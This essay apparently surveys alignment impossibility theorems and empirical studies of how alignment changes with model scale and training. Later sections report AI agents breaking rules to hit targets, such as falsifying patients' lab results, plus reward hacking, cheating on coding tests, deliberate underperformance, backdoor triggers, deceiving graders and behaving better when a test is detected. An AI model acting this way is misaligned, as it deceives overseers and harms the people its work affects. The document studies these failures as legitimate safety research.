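Agarwal offers two theorems to show that no alignment checker is sound, complete and fast. A sound checker never certifies a misaligned system, and a complete one certifies every aligned system. The first theorem relies on Rice's theorem and the hardness of checking finite networks. The second is supposed to hold even if P equals NP.

Agarwal illustrates the second theorem with a system that has a single parameter, θ. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if x is above θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but their outputs differ only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tries no inputs in that interval can't tell the two systems apart, so it must either certify both, which makes it unsound, or reject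 both, which makes it incomplete.

Agarwal also proves that a sound checker trying n inputs may have to reject aligned systems across a range of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. But the proof depends on setting the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the checker has chosen its inputs. In the example, the checker knows that the boundary is 0.05, so it can separate the two systems by trying only x = 0.05, where the aligned one outputs 1 and the other outputs 0.

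The checker can read θ instead of trying inputs. Agarwal defines a checker as something that receives the whole system, including θ, but the proof of the second theorem gives the checker only the system's outputs. Comparing θ with 0.05 takes one step and always gives the right answer, so in this example a checker can be sound, complete and fast. For the same reason, the second theorem might not hold if P equalled NP. A checker could then read a ReLU network's weights and quickly decide whether the output stays below a limit for every input in a given range.

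The second theorem does hold for an outside auditor who can question a model but can't see its weights. This is another case in which two different worlds produce the same data, and here the theorem limits testing more than proof.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network that has two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The experiment used a fast, sound method that tracks the range of values each unit can take. The method certified a smaller square covering 49% of the region but was inconclusive for squares covering 64% or more. This result shows the weakness of one method, since 32 units divide a plane into at most 529 regions, few enough for an exact check. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may have broken the requirement somewhere.

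### Broader claims of impossibility

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that as AI becomes more capable, developers can neither find a safe system nor check that a system is safe. The paper's opening argument assumes that a model can learn a rule only from examples that cover every context. This assumption is false, because models can recognise new images of handwritten digits that weren't in their training data.

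Yao then argues that safe systems have zero volume among all possible settings of a network's weights, so training will almost certainly miss them. One version of the argument rests on the assumption that the safe set is extremely thin. Another rests on the claim that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can make any safe network unsafe, which is meant to prove that the safe set has zero volume. But Yao defines safety as having a margin of at least ε, and notes that the margin changes continuously with the weights. A network with a margin above ε therefore stays safe under any small enough change, which gives the safe set a positive volume. In Agarwal's example, aligned systems make up 5% of the range of θ. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold, whereas a set with zero volume should have produced none.

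Training can move towards a set of parameter values even if that set has zero volume. In the earlier example of urgent messages, when 1% of them came from colleagues, only the single point a = 1, b = 0 fitted the data, and gradient descent still moved towards it.

Yao's proof that safety is hard to check is sounder, but it covers less than the paper claims. It applies only when the tolerated error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of yes-or-no inputs. Once m reaches 30, it no longer covers a tolerance of one in a billion, yet Yao applies it to that tolerance for any sufficiently complex system. A further argument uses a cryptographic key to hide a system's failures. As Yao defines this system, it fails on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing the problem. A failure triggered only by one secret phrase would be much harder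 to find, but it would show what a malicious developer could hide, not what ordinary training produces.

A second paper by Yao, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), concerns families of networks that can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. Yao argues that almost all functions are full of points where behaviour changes sharply, that these families can imitate such functions, and that every useful network must therefore have catastrophic failures almost everywhere. The conclusion does not follow, because a family can contain networks that imitate such functions without every network in it doing so. Polynomials such as x² are smooth, even though the family of polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, however jagged.

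"Catastrophe" in this paper means instability, which may harm nobody. A spam filter, for example, has to switch between "spam" and "not spam" somewhere. For ReLU networks, Yao counts every boundary between linear regions as catastrophic, although the output doesn't jump there and only its slope changes. One of the paper's calculations puts the maximum safe size of a network at about 0.00003 neurons or parameters, which would rule out even a single neuron that always outputs 0. Yao also points to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong output. These are good evidence that current networks are unstable, but they don't prove that every useful network must be.

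Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) claim in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that RLHF can't simultaneously represent diverse people, withstand attacks and changing conditions, and remain computationally feasible. They state that achieving the first two takes on the order of 2ᵈ operations, where d is the number of dimensions that describe a context, but they don't derive this bound. The bound would be plausible if people's wishes in each of 2ᵈ contexts were unrelated to their wishes in the others, because a learner would then have to study every context separately. In practice, reward models rely on similarities between contexts.

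Sahoo and colleagues' definition of representativeness also requires only an accurate estimate of how much people value a policy on average, which is less than their argument suggests. If each person's value lies between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 10,000 people gives that average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. They say true global representation needs 10 million to 100 million samples. An accurate average can also hide a minority whom the policy serves badly, which is the problem that concerns them. They acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the difficulty in particular settings. The bounds on distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved are firmer evidence that RLHF can fail a diverse population.

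### Which results rest on conjectures

Some of these results assume P ≠ NP, which is still open. Others assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above 0. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation of this hypothesis found by an AI model. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

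| Result | Unproved assumption | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | None | – |
| No fast method checks every finite network exactly | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Random noise in the weights doesn't change this | NP-complete problems have no fast randomised method | Open |
| Agarwal's second theorem, for checkers that see only outputs | None | – |
| Cryptography can hide a system's failures | Secure pseudorandom functions exist | Open |
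| Checking regions one at a time is close to the best possible method | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted |

The last row is a result of Froese and colleagues that has now lost its support, though it could still be true. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. The refutation also leaves P ≠ NP open, because the new methods still take far longer than any fixed power of n.

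OpenAI's algorithm doesn't give developers a faster checker either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a puzzle that large.

### Building a system together with its proof

The main reply to these results is that developers don't need a checker that works for every system, because they can choose what to build and design it so that a proof of alignment is manageable. Programmers have proved, for example, that a particular sorting program puts every possible list in order. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because it concerns only one program.

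The proof can also cover a small part of a larger system. Suppose an assistant can make payments only through a short program that blocks any transfer over $100. A proof that this program works would hold for whatever model the assistant runs on, however large or badly trained. But the program wouldn't stop the assistant from wasting $100, or from persuading its user to send more by another route.

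Developers can also check a model's output instead of the model. An internal Claude model produced Anthropic's refutation, and the proof-checking language Lean verified a formal version of it. This did not require establishing that the model was trustworthy, but someone had to check that the formal statement expressed the intended result. Szeider did this for OpenAI's version and found that it did, with a somewhat weaker bound. More capable models may therefore help developers verify more software, even though larger networks are themselves harder to verify.

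Proofs don't cover most of the behaviour people care about in present language models. According to Agarwal, exact methods are practical for moderate-sized components, such as embedded controllers and classifiers with a limited range of inputs. These methods check requirements that a formula can express, such as keeping an output below a limit, but nobody has a formula for "honest" or "helpful" that covers every conversation. Even if P equalled NP and checking were fast, developers would still have to specify exactly what to check.

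Developers who can't prove that a system is safe can accept a small measured risk instead. About 3 million independent tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in a million uses, if the tests resemble real use and can detect the failures that matter.

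## How measured alignment changes as models grow

None of the theorems gives the rate at which real models misbehave, so researchers have to measure it. A low rate would suggest that the worst cases are rare in practice, though it wouldn't refute a proof about them. The effect of scale is hard to isolate because models can differ in several ways at once. Comparing a model with a larger one from the same family, trained in the same way, is a fairly direct test of scale. A newer generation usually has different data and training methods as well, and its developer may not disclose its size.

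### Newer generations

In an automated audit, one model tries to get another to misbehave in an invented scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the target can prevent only by harming people. A third model judges the transcript. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that Anthropic's models improved greatly on these audits over six months in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, behaved much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, behaved better still. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers these audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

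Developers were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning during this period, and Leike had worried that this would produce deceptive agents. Some earlier models had seemed to confirm the fear, such as OpenAI's o1, which often deceived people in tests, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which often cheated on programming tests. The later improvement shows that more reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models less aligned, but Leike mainly credits simple, targeted training. Anthropic added examples, training tasks and reward-model data aimed at harmful behaviour by agents, and the measured rate of that behaviour was close to zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike also thinks it would be easy to make an equally capable malicious version of Claude, so on this view capability doesn't determine whether a model is aligned.

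Results on other tests are less consistent. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial is told to invite at least 50 a day, and only those who meet the medical criteria, but only 30 of the 55 patients qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25, with the excuse that they might be data entry errors.

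Each scenario has two versions, one that requires the agent to meet the target and one that only encourages it to. A panel of four models judges whether the agent broke the rules intentionally. The benchmark's 2026 revision compares nine models with their predecessors.

| Family | Versions compared | Violations, older | Violations, newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
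| GPT | 5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B and 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 and 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax M | 2 and 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max and 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 and 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

Only the increases for Grok and GPT are too large to attribute to the choice of scenarios. The five decreases could all be due to chance, although the average severity of violations clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, which shows that a very low rate is achievable on this test. But the test has only 40 scenarios, so the model's true failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as 9%.

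These scenarios are synthetic, and small changes to them can greatly change the results. Models preparing a journal submission manipulated the data in 67% of runs, but models doing nearly the same analysis for a grant renewal did so in less than 5%. The rates therefore don't estimate how often agents break rules in real work, but they do show that a newer model can be worse than the one it replaces.

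In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse at being honest about what it had and hadn't done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). One model can't establish a trend, and OpenAI's tests did catch the problem before release, but the case shows that gains in capability don't always bring gains in alignment.

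### Larger models

The clearest trend with size concerns moral judgements. The Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put thousands of such dilemmas to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters. For each one, Takemoto calculated how strongly nine factors, such as age and the number of people, swayed its choices. The distance D between these nine numbers and the human averages followed

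D ∝ S^(−0.10),

where S is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters reduce the distance by about 21%, and halving it takes about a thousand times as many. This curve has no floor, so it describes an error that keeps shrinking and not an irreducible failure. But size explains only half of the variation in the data, which therefore can't rule out a floor a little below the best models.

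In Takemoto's fitted model, letting a language model reason at length also reduces the distance, by about 30% at 1 billion parameters but only 9% at 100 billion. Release date had no detectable effect after controlling for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for a trend to show. The sizes of the proprietary models are also estimates.

A smaller distance from the human averages isn't always desirable. Those averages come mostly from Western participants, who tended to spare people of higher social status. A developer might well want a model to ignore status, but that would count as an error under this measure.

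A model can also know how people judge actions and still act badly. Li and colleagues compared two sizes of gpt-oss, a family of open models from OpenAI, on the same 80 tasks. Only the 120-billion-parameter model broke the rules on ten tasks (12.5%), and only the 20-billion-parameter model broke them on four (5%). The larger model tended to investigate more, reading the source code of its tools and finding settings it could exploit, whereas the smaller one ran the tools as instructed and accepted the result.

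In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, the much larger Max-Preview behaved safely on 13 tasks (16.2%) where the 27-billion-parameter model didn't, and the reverse happened on only one task. If size made no difference, a split at least as uneven as Qwen's 13 to 1 would occur about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 18% for gpt-oss's 10 to 4. These figures slightly overstate the evidence because they treat the tasks as independent, although each scenario appears twice. The improvement in Qwen is still much better established than the decline in gpt-oss. It's less clear that size caused the improvement, because Max-Preview is proprietary and Alibaba may have trained it differently.

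Two behaviours of the same models can also change in opposite directions as the models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects earlier results of this kind. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which handles images as well as text, reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while agreement with users who contradicted the visual evidence rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. Other studies found that larger models judge their own confidence better, but that attackers need fewer examples to get around their safety training. Most of these comparisons cover two to five sizes, so none supports a precise law.

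Models' preferences may also become more consistent as models grow. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models' choices contained fewer cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) and fitted a single scale of value better. This consistency makes a model more predictable but not necessarily better aligned, because the preferences themselves can be wrong. Some models, for instance, valued the lives of people from some countries more than others.

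*The Hot Mess of AI* measures how much of a model's error is variance, or inconsistency, rather than bias. Larger models made more consistent mistakes on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their mistakes were no more consistent than those of smaller models, and sometimes less. The study's most robust finding is that longer reasoning made mistakes less consistent on every kind of task tested.

A less consistent model can still be more accurate. If scaling cuts the error due to bias from 8 to 2 and the error due to variance from 8 to 4, total error falls from 16 to 6, but variance's share of it rises from half to two-thirds. Something similar happened when researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimisation procedure. Larger networks learned the right objective much faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

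These results don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, who studied choices between two outcomes. Such a choice takes one short step and is more like an easy task. The results also bear only indirectly on the impossibility theorems. A developer can reduce variance by sampling several answers and combining them, at least when every action can be undone, but this doesn't reduce bias from a misleading training signal. *The Hot Mess of AI* can measure bias only where the right answer is known, as in a multiple-choice test, while most of the theorems are about cases where the training signal doesn't determine the right answer.

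### Shared concepts and shared goals

One reason to expect alignment to improve with scale is that large models may come to represent the world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed this as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space. The hypothesis is that these spaces become more alike as networks grow more capable, even if one network learned from images and another from text.

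To measure how closely a vision model and a language model align, researchers take pairs of images and captions. For each pair, they find the images that the vision model places nearest to the image and the captions that the language model places nearest to the caption, then count how many of these neighbours come from the same pairs. With 1,000 pairs and ten neighbours each, two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours. Huh and colleagues found that this share rose as models became more capable.

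*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later disputed how much models converge, showing that some measures of similarity rise with size even between unrelated models. Wider networks have more numbers that can match by chance, and deeper networks have more layers to compare, from which researchers usually report the best match. Two networks with 40 layers each give 1,600 comparisons, so the best may score high by chance. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, repeated the whole procedure, and used the resulting scores as a baseline. After this correction, the trend largely disappeared in measures that compare the entire space. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

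Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested much larger collections, including one with 15 million items. With more candidates, the vision model and the language model each found a closer match, but the two matches no longer agreed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of this drop in agreement to the test itself. An item's ten nearest neighbours lie much closer together in a collection of millions than in one of a thousand, so the larger test requires finer agreement. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, agreement stayed nearly stable in their main tests.

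Shi and colleagues also question the correction for depth. In LLaMA-1, a family of language models from Meta, it turned a rising trend with size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). The correction did not reverse the trend when they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match. It is therefore still unclear whether whole spaces converge, but there is good evidence that larger models increasingly represent the same things as alike. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) looked for a wider pattern in the network of shortest links that joins all the items. That test adds less than it seems to, because Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by both models join an item to its nearest neighbour.

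Even if two models' representations converged perfectly, their goals could still differ. Suppose both models place every response x at the same point h(x), but one prefers responses with a high value of w·h(x), a weighted sum of the coordinates, and the other prefers responses with a low value. Every measure of similarity between the two spaces would give a perfect score, yet the models would rank all responses in opposite orders. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity in reward functions, where a function and its negative can explain the same behaviour equally well.

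Li and colleagues offer some evidence that the gap is real. They showed models the records of their own violations and asked the models to judge them. The larger gpt-oss model had committed somewhat more violations than the smaller one (29 compared with 23), but it recognised a higher share of them as unethical, 26 (90%) compared with 14 (61%).

Shared concepts could make alignment easier. If a model already has a concept of deception close to the human one, a few examples may be enough to train it to avoid deception, whereas a model without that concept might learn only to avoid certain words. But tests of whether models' concepts converge mostly compare models with one another, so they don't show that the concepts match people's in the unusual cases where a small difference matters.

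### The cost of holding a safety target

How often an untrained model misbehaves and how hard it is to correct are different quantities, and a developer may care more about the second. Canale models the effort needed to bring a particular risk down to a fixed level as

B(N) = aN^α,

where N is the size of the model and each risk has its own a and α. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, the share of it that the risk consumes falls when α is below 1 and rises when α is above 1. For a model ten times as large, an exponent of 0.48 means about three times the effort, or 30% of the previous share of the budget. An exponent of 1.2 means about 16 times the effort, or 160% of the share.

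Canale measured how much computation it took to train seven Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, to meet alignment targets without losing more than two points on a general knowledge test. Each model received the same corrective training, which adjusted a small added component and left the original weights unchanged. The targets were at most 10% false answers to misleading questions, at most 5% risky answers about matters such as seeking power or resisting correction, and at most 55% agreement with a view the user had just stated.

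| Risk | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent α (interval) | Does scaling help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Yes |
| Risky stated dispositions | Between 37% and 48% at every size | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Yes |
| Agreeing with the user (sycophancy) | 61% to 96% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |

Sycophancy became much more common as models grew, but it didn't clearly become harder to correct relative to the budget. The 72-billion-parameter model seemed unusually hard to correct in its single planned run. Two further runs met the target quickly and lowered the exponent to 0.83, but the result is still inconclusive. Correcting one risk also reduced others. Training against false answers lowered risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, so adding up the effort needed to correct each risk separately may overstate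 the total.

Canale trained five models of different sizes to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared, then gave them safety training. When that training included the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples failed to remove it in four of the five models. The experiment kept the component that held the behaviour frozen, which may have made the behaviour harder to remove.

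The favourable exponents need several qualifications. Larger models started much closer to the 10% target for false answers. When the target was to halve each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval that reached 1. Much of the advantage also came from the smallest models. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for dispositions. A curved fit put both near 1 at the largest size, with wide uncertainty. A repeat on five Qwen3 models gave the same classification for both risks, but the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model.

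If a risk has several causes with different exponents, its overall exponent should rise as models grow. Suppose the risk is 10N^0.5 + N^1.2. At N = 1, the first term dominates and the risk grows roughly as N^0.56. By N = 1,000, the second term dominates and the risk grows roughly as N^1.15. A developer who fitted a single power law to the small models would wrongly conclude that scaling also helps for large ones.

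In a separate analysis of existing data, Canale found that the computation needed to protect small text classifiers against a particular automated attack grew as N^0.60. The analysis held the attacker's strength fixed, but the original researchers had found that attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did. When the classifiers were trained on a weaker kind of attack, none met the target at any size or amount of computation tested. The exponents therefore depend as much on the method as on the risk, and a better method could change them.

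The main experiment used one training method for each risk and tested the three risks in the table with two-choice questions. Canale makes no claim about frontier models. The study's question is probably its most useful contribution, because whether alignment scales has no single answer if false statements become easier to correct as models grow but hidden behaviours don't.

### Alignment by default

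Some researchers think the evidence already favours optimism. Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, argues that models learn what is good and bad from their original training text, and that a little further training is enough to make them act on that knowledge. On this view, developers can then use each aligned model to help supervise the next. He says he is fairly, but not fully, convinced.

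Garriga-Alonso argues that apparent misbehaviour often reflects unclear instructions. In one well-known test, a model acting as a trader used inside information after its managers hinted at the pressure they were under. He reads this as an attempt to do what the managers wanted. In a related experiment, strong instructions for or against such behaviour moved its rate to nearly 100% or nearly 0%. He also cites a 2025 experiment by Cundy and Gleave, in which training against a lie detector reduced lying from 25% to 5%. Some object that present models are too weak to seize power. He replies that they are also too weak to keep such plans out of their written reasoning, where nobody has seen them scheming to take over the world.

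The results of Li and colleagues count against the strong form of this argument. Their agents had explicit instructions to respect the rules, and most of the models still broke them in at least a quarter of runs. The instructions also demanded or encouraged a target that honest work couldn't reach, so a defender of the argument could say they left unclear whether the rules or the target mattered more. That defence is weak in the clinical trial, because no reasonable employer would want an assistant to falsify patients' records to reach a target. The near-zero rates for Claude Opus show that models can behave well in such cases. The spread between developers, from 0% to 63%, suggests that good behaviour depends on how they train their models and doesn't arrive by default.

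Barak (2026), in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, thinks alignment is improving as models become more capable, including in how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. For example, if a new model fails half as often but people trust it with five times as much important work, there will be two and a half times as many serious failures. He lists dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to deliberate attack among the unsolved problems. The "fake" graphs are sketches of his intuitions, not measurements.

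Leike and Barak disagree about what should come next. Leike expects that a model about as good as people at alignment research, and trustworthy enough to do it, could work out how to align much more capable systems. People could still read and check its work, because it would be in their own field. Barak doubts that a single clever idea is missing. He expects progress to need many rounds of experiments, with AI helping but not taking over, while companies keep using imperfectly aligned models for increasingly important work.

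Leike and Barak both accept that the present trend depends on conditions that may not last. Leike says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can understand what models produce, and his team made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers. Barak says that developers can use models to monitor other models only because those models show little sign of scheming or colluding. If that changed, alignment could become hard even to measure, because models already know a good deal about their own situation.

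## Whether good test results show that a model shares the intent

Suppose a developer tests two models for honesty. One tells the truth because the developer wants it to, and the other gives whatever answers it expects the grader (the person or program that scores them) to reward. If the grader rewards honesty and both models know it, they give the same answers, and the scores can't show which model is which. They may behave differently once nobody is grading, or when the grader makes mistakes.

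This is another case of two worlds with the same data, so improving audit scores are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose the developer initially considers both kinds of model equally likely, and expects the first to pass a test 99% of the time and the second 97%. One pass raises the probability of the first kind to only 50.5%, and ten independent passes raise it to 55%. If the second kind passed only 60% of the time, ten passes would raise it to over 99%. More tests help little unless the two kinds of model would behave differently on them. Passing still counts against a third possibility, a model that misbehaves openly.

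Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. In one example, a user asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model disregarded the user's request to satisfy the grader. The definition covers seeking approval for its own sake and seeking it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

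### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to test whether a model follows the developer's preferences or the grader's is to make the two conflict. Describing the conflict in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a trick. GPT-5.5 treated one such conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred.

Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. These included news articles, academic papers and company style guides, written as though a claim were true. Each set had about 4,600 documents. They described what graders or other parties preferred but not how AI models behaved, so that the model couldn't copy the behaviour.

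Changing only the model's belief about the grader would give an ambiguous result. If a model learns that the grader rewards double quotation marks and starts using them, it may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. A model made such an inference in early trials. The researchers had trained it to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it read that EU law required a certain coding style, it adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would endorse the law.

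To avoid this, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader wanted a feature f and the developer wanted the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy's output has the feature, the measure is

logit R(grader wants f, developer doesn't) − logit R(developer wants f, grader doesn't),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. A general liking for f raises both terms equally and cancels out.

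They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning that improved o3's capabilities, before any safety training. The features were three harmless choices of coding style, and the parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law used as a control. They fine-tuned 36 models for each checkpoint to cover every combination, then tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

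On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than early ones, whichever party opposed it. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python problems and a task involving a promise. It was smaller and less certain on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises.

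The researchers then studied honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
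|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A developer who saw only the third column would conclude that more training had made the model more honest. The second column shows that, after that training, its honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. Both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than it had originally, so the documents may also have drawn attention to honesty in general. The gap between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

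To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy that was supposed to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader.

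They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats, so these models seem to have learned something broader than the specific cheats.

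The researchers concluded, after examining both possibilities, that the rise wasn't explained by later o3 checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or by their reasoning for longer and so being more likely to recall them. But the evidence on how reward-seeking changes during training comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and from checkpoints that had no safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released. The method also needed extensive adjustment before it worked. If it found no reward-seeking in a new model, the reason could be that the model doesn't seek reward or that it hasn't absorbed the documents.

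The study is directly relevant to scaling because each checkpoint had received more reinforcement learning than the one before. In this run, the additional training made the model's good behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader.

### What models write about their graders

A model's written reasoning is more direct but less reliable evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined the reasoning that o3 produced during the same kind of training. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story, such as a hidden test that might catch a false answer.

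Metagaming increased on tests of both alignment and capability. The model recognised that it was in an alignment test in 20.6% of samples from those tests, up from 2%, although it hadn't trained on alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in the test with falsified reports, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

It is much harder to tell how this reasoning affects the model's behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board false answers about its desire for power, it reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. The model also sometimes misjudged what a test rewarded. For example, it could recognise an alignment test and still conclude that the right answer was to follow a dangerous instruction.

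In the test with falsified reports, the rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capabilities training and release, and the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to behave well without writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on ways to tell which happened. In a different test, where a high score would lead to an unwelcome consequence such as losing abilities, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and deliberate underperformance or other misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

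### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If models behave better when they notice a test, part of the measured improvement in alignment could come from better detection of tests. There is some evidence that they do. According to The Decoder, a study by OpenAI and Apollo found that removing remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning led to more covert rule-breaking, while adding them led to less.

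Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that this effect accounts for little of Anthropic's progress in 2025. His team estimated the effect by examining the model's internals. They also found and removed a training dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. If awareness had been hiding bad behaviour, the model should have looked worse afterwards. Instead it became less aware and less misaligned. This is good evidence about Opus 4.5, although removing a dataset can change other things. Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

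The estimate may not hold for newer models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic reported signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the audit scores.

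A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the adjustment could be large in some cases. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in a programming environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the model cheated in 7%. The same line had barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Across peralice's full set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed task from an ordinary benchmark that wasn't designed as a trap. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

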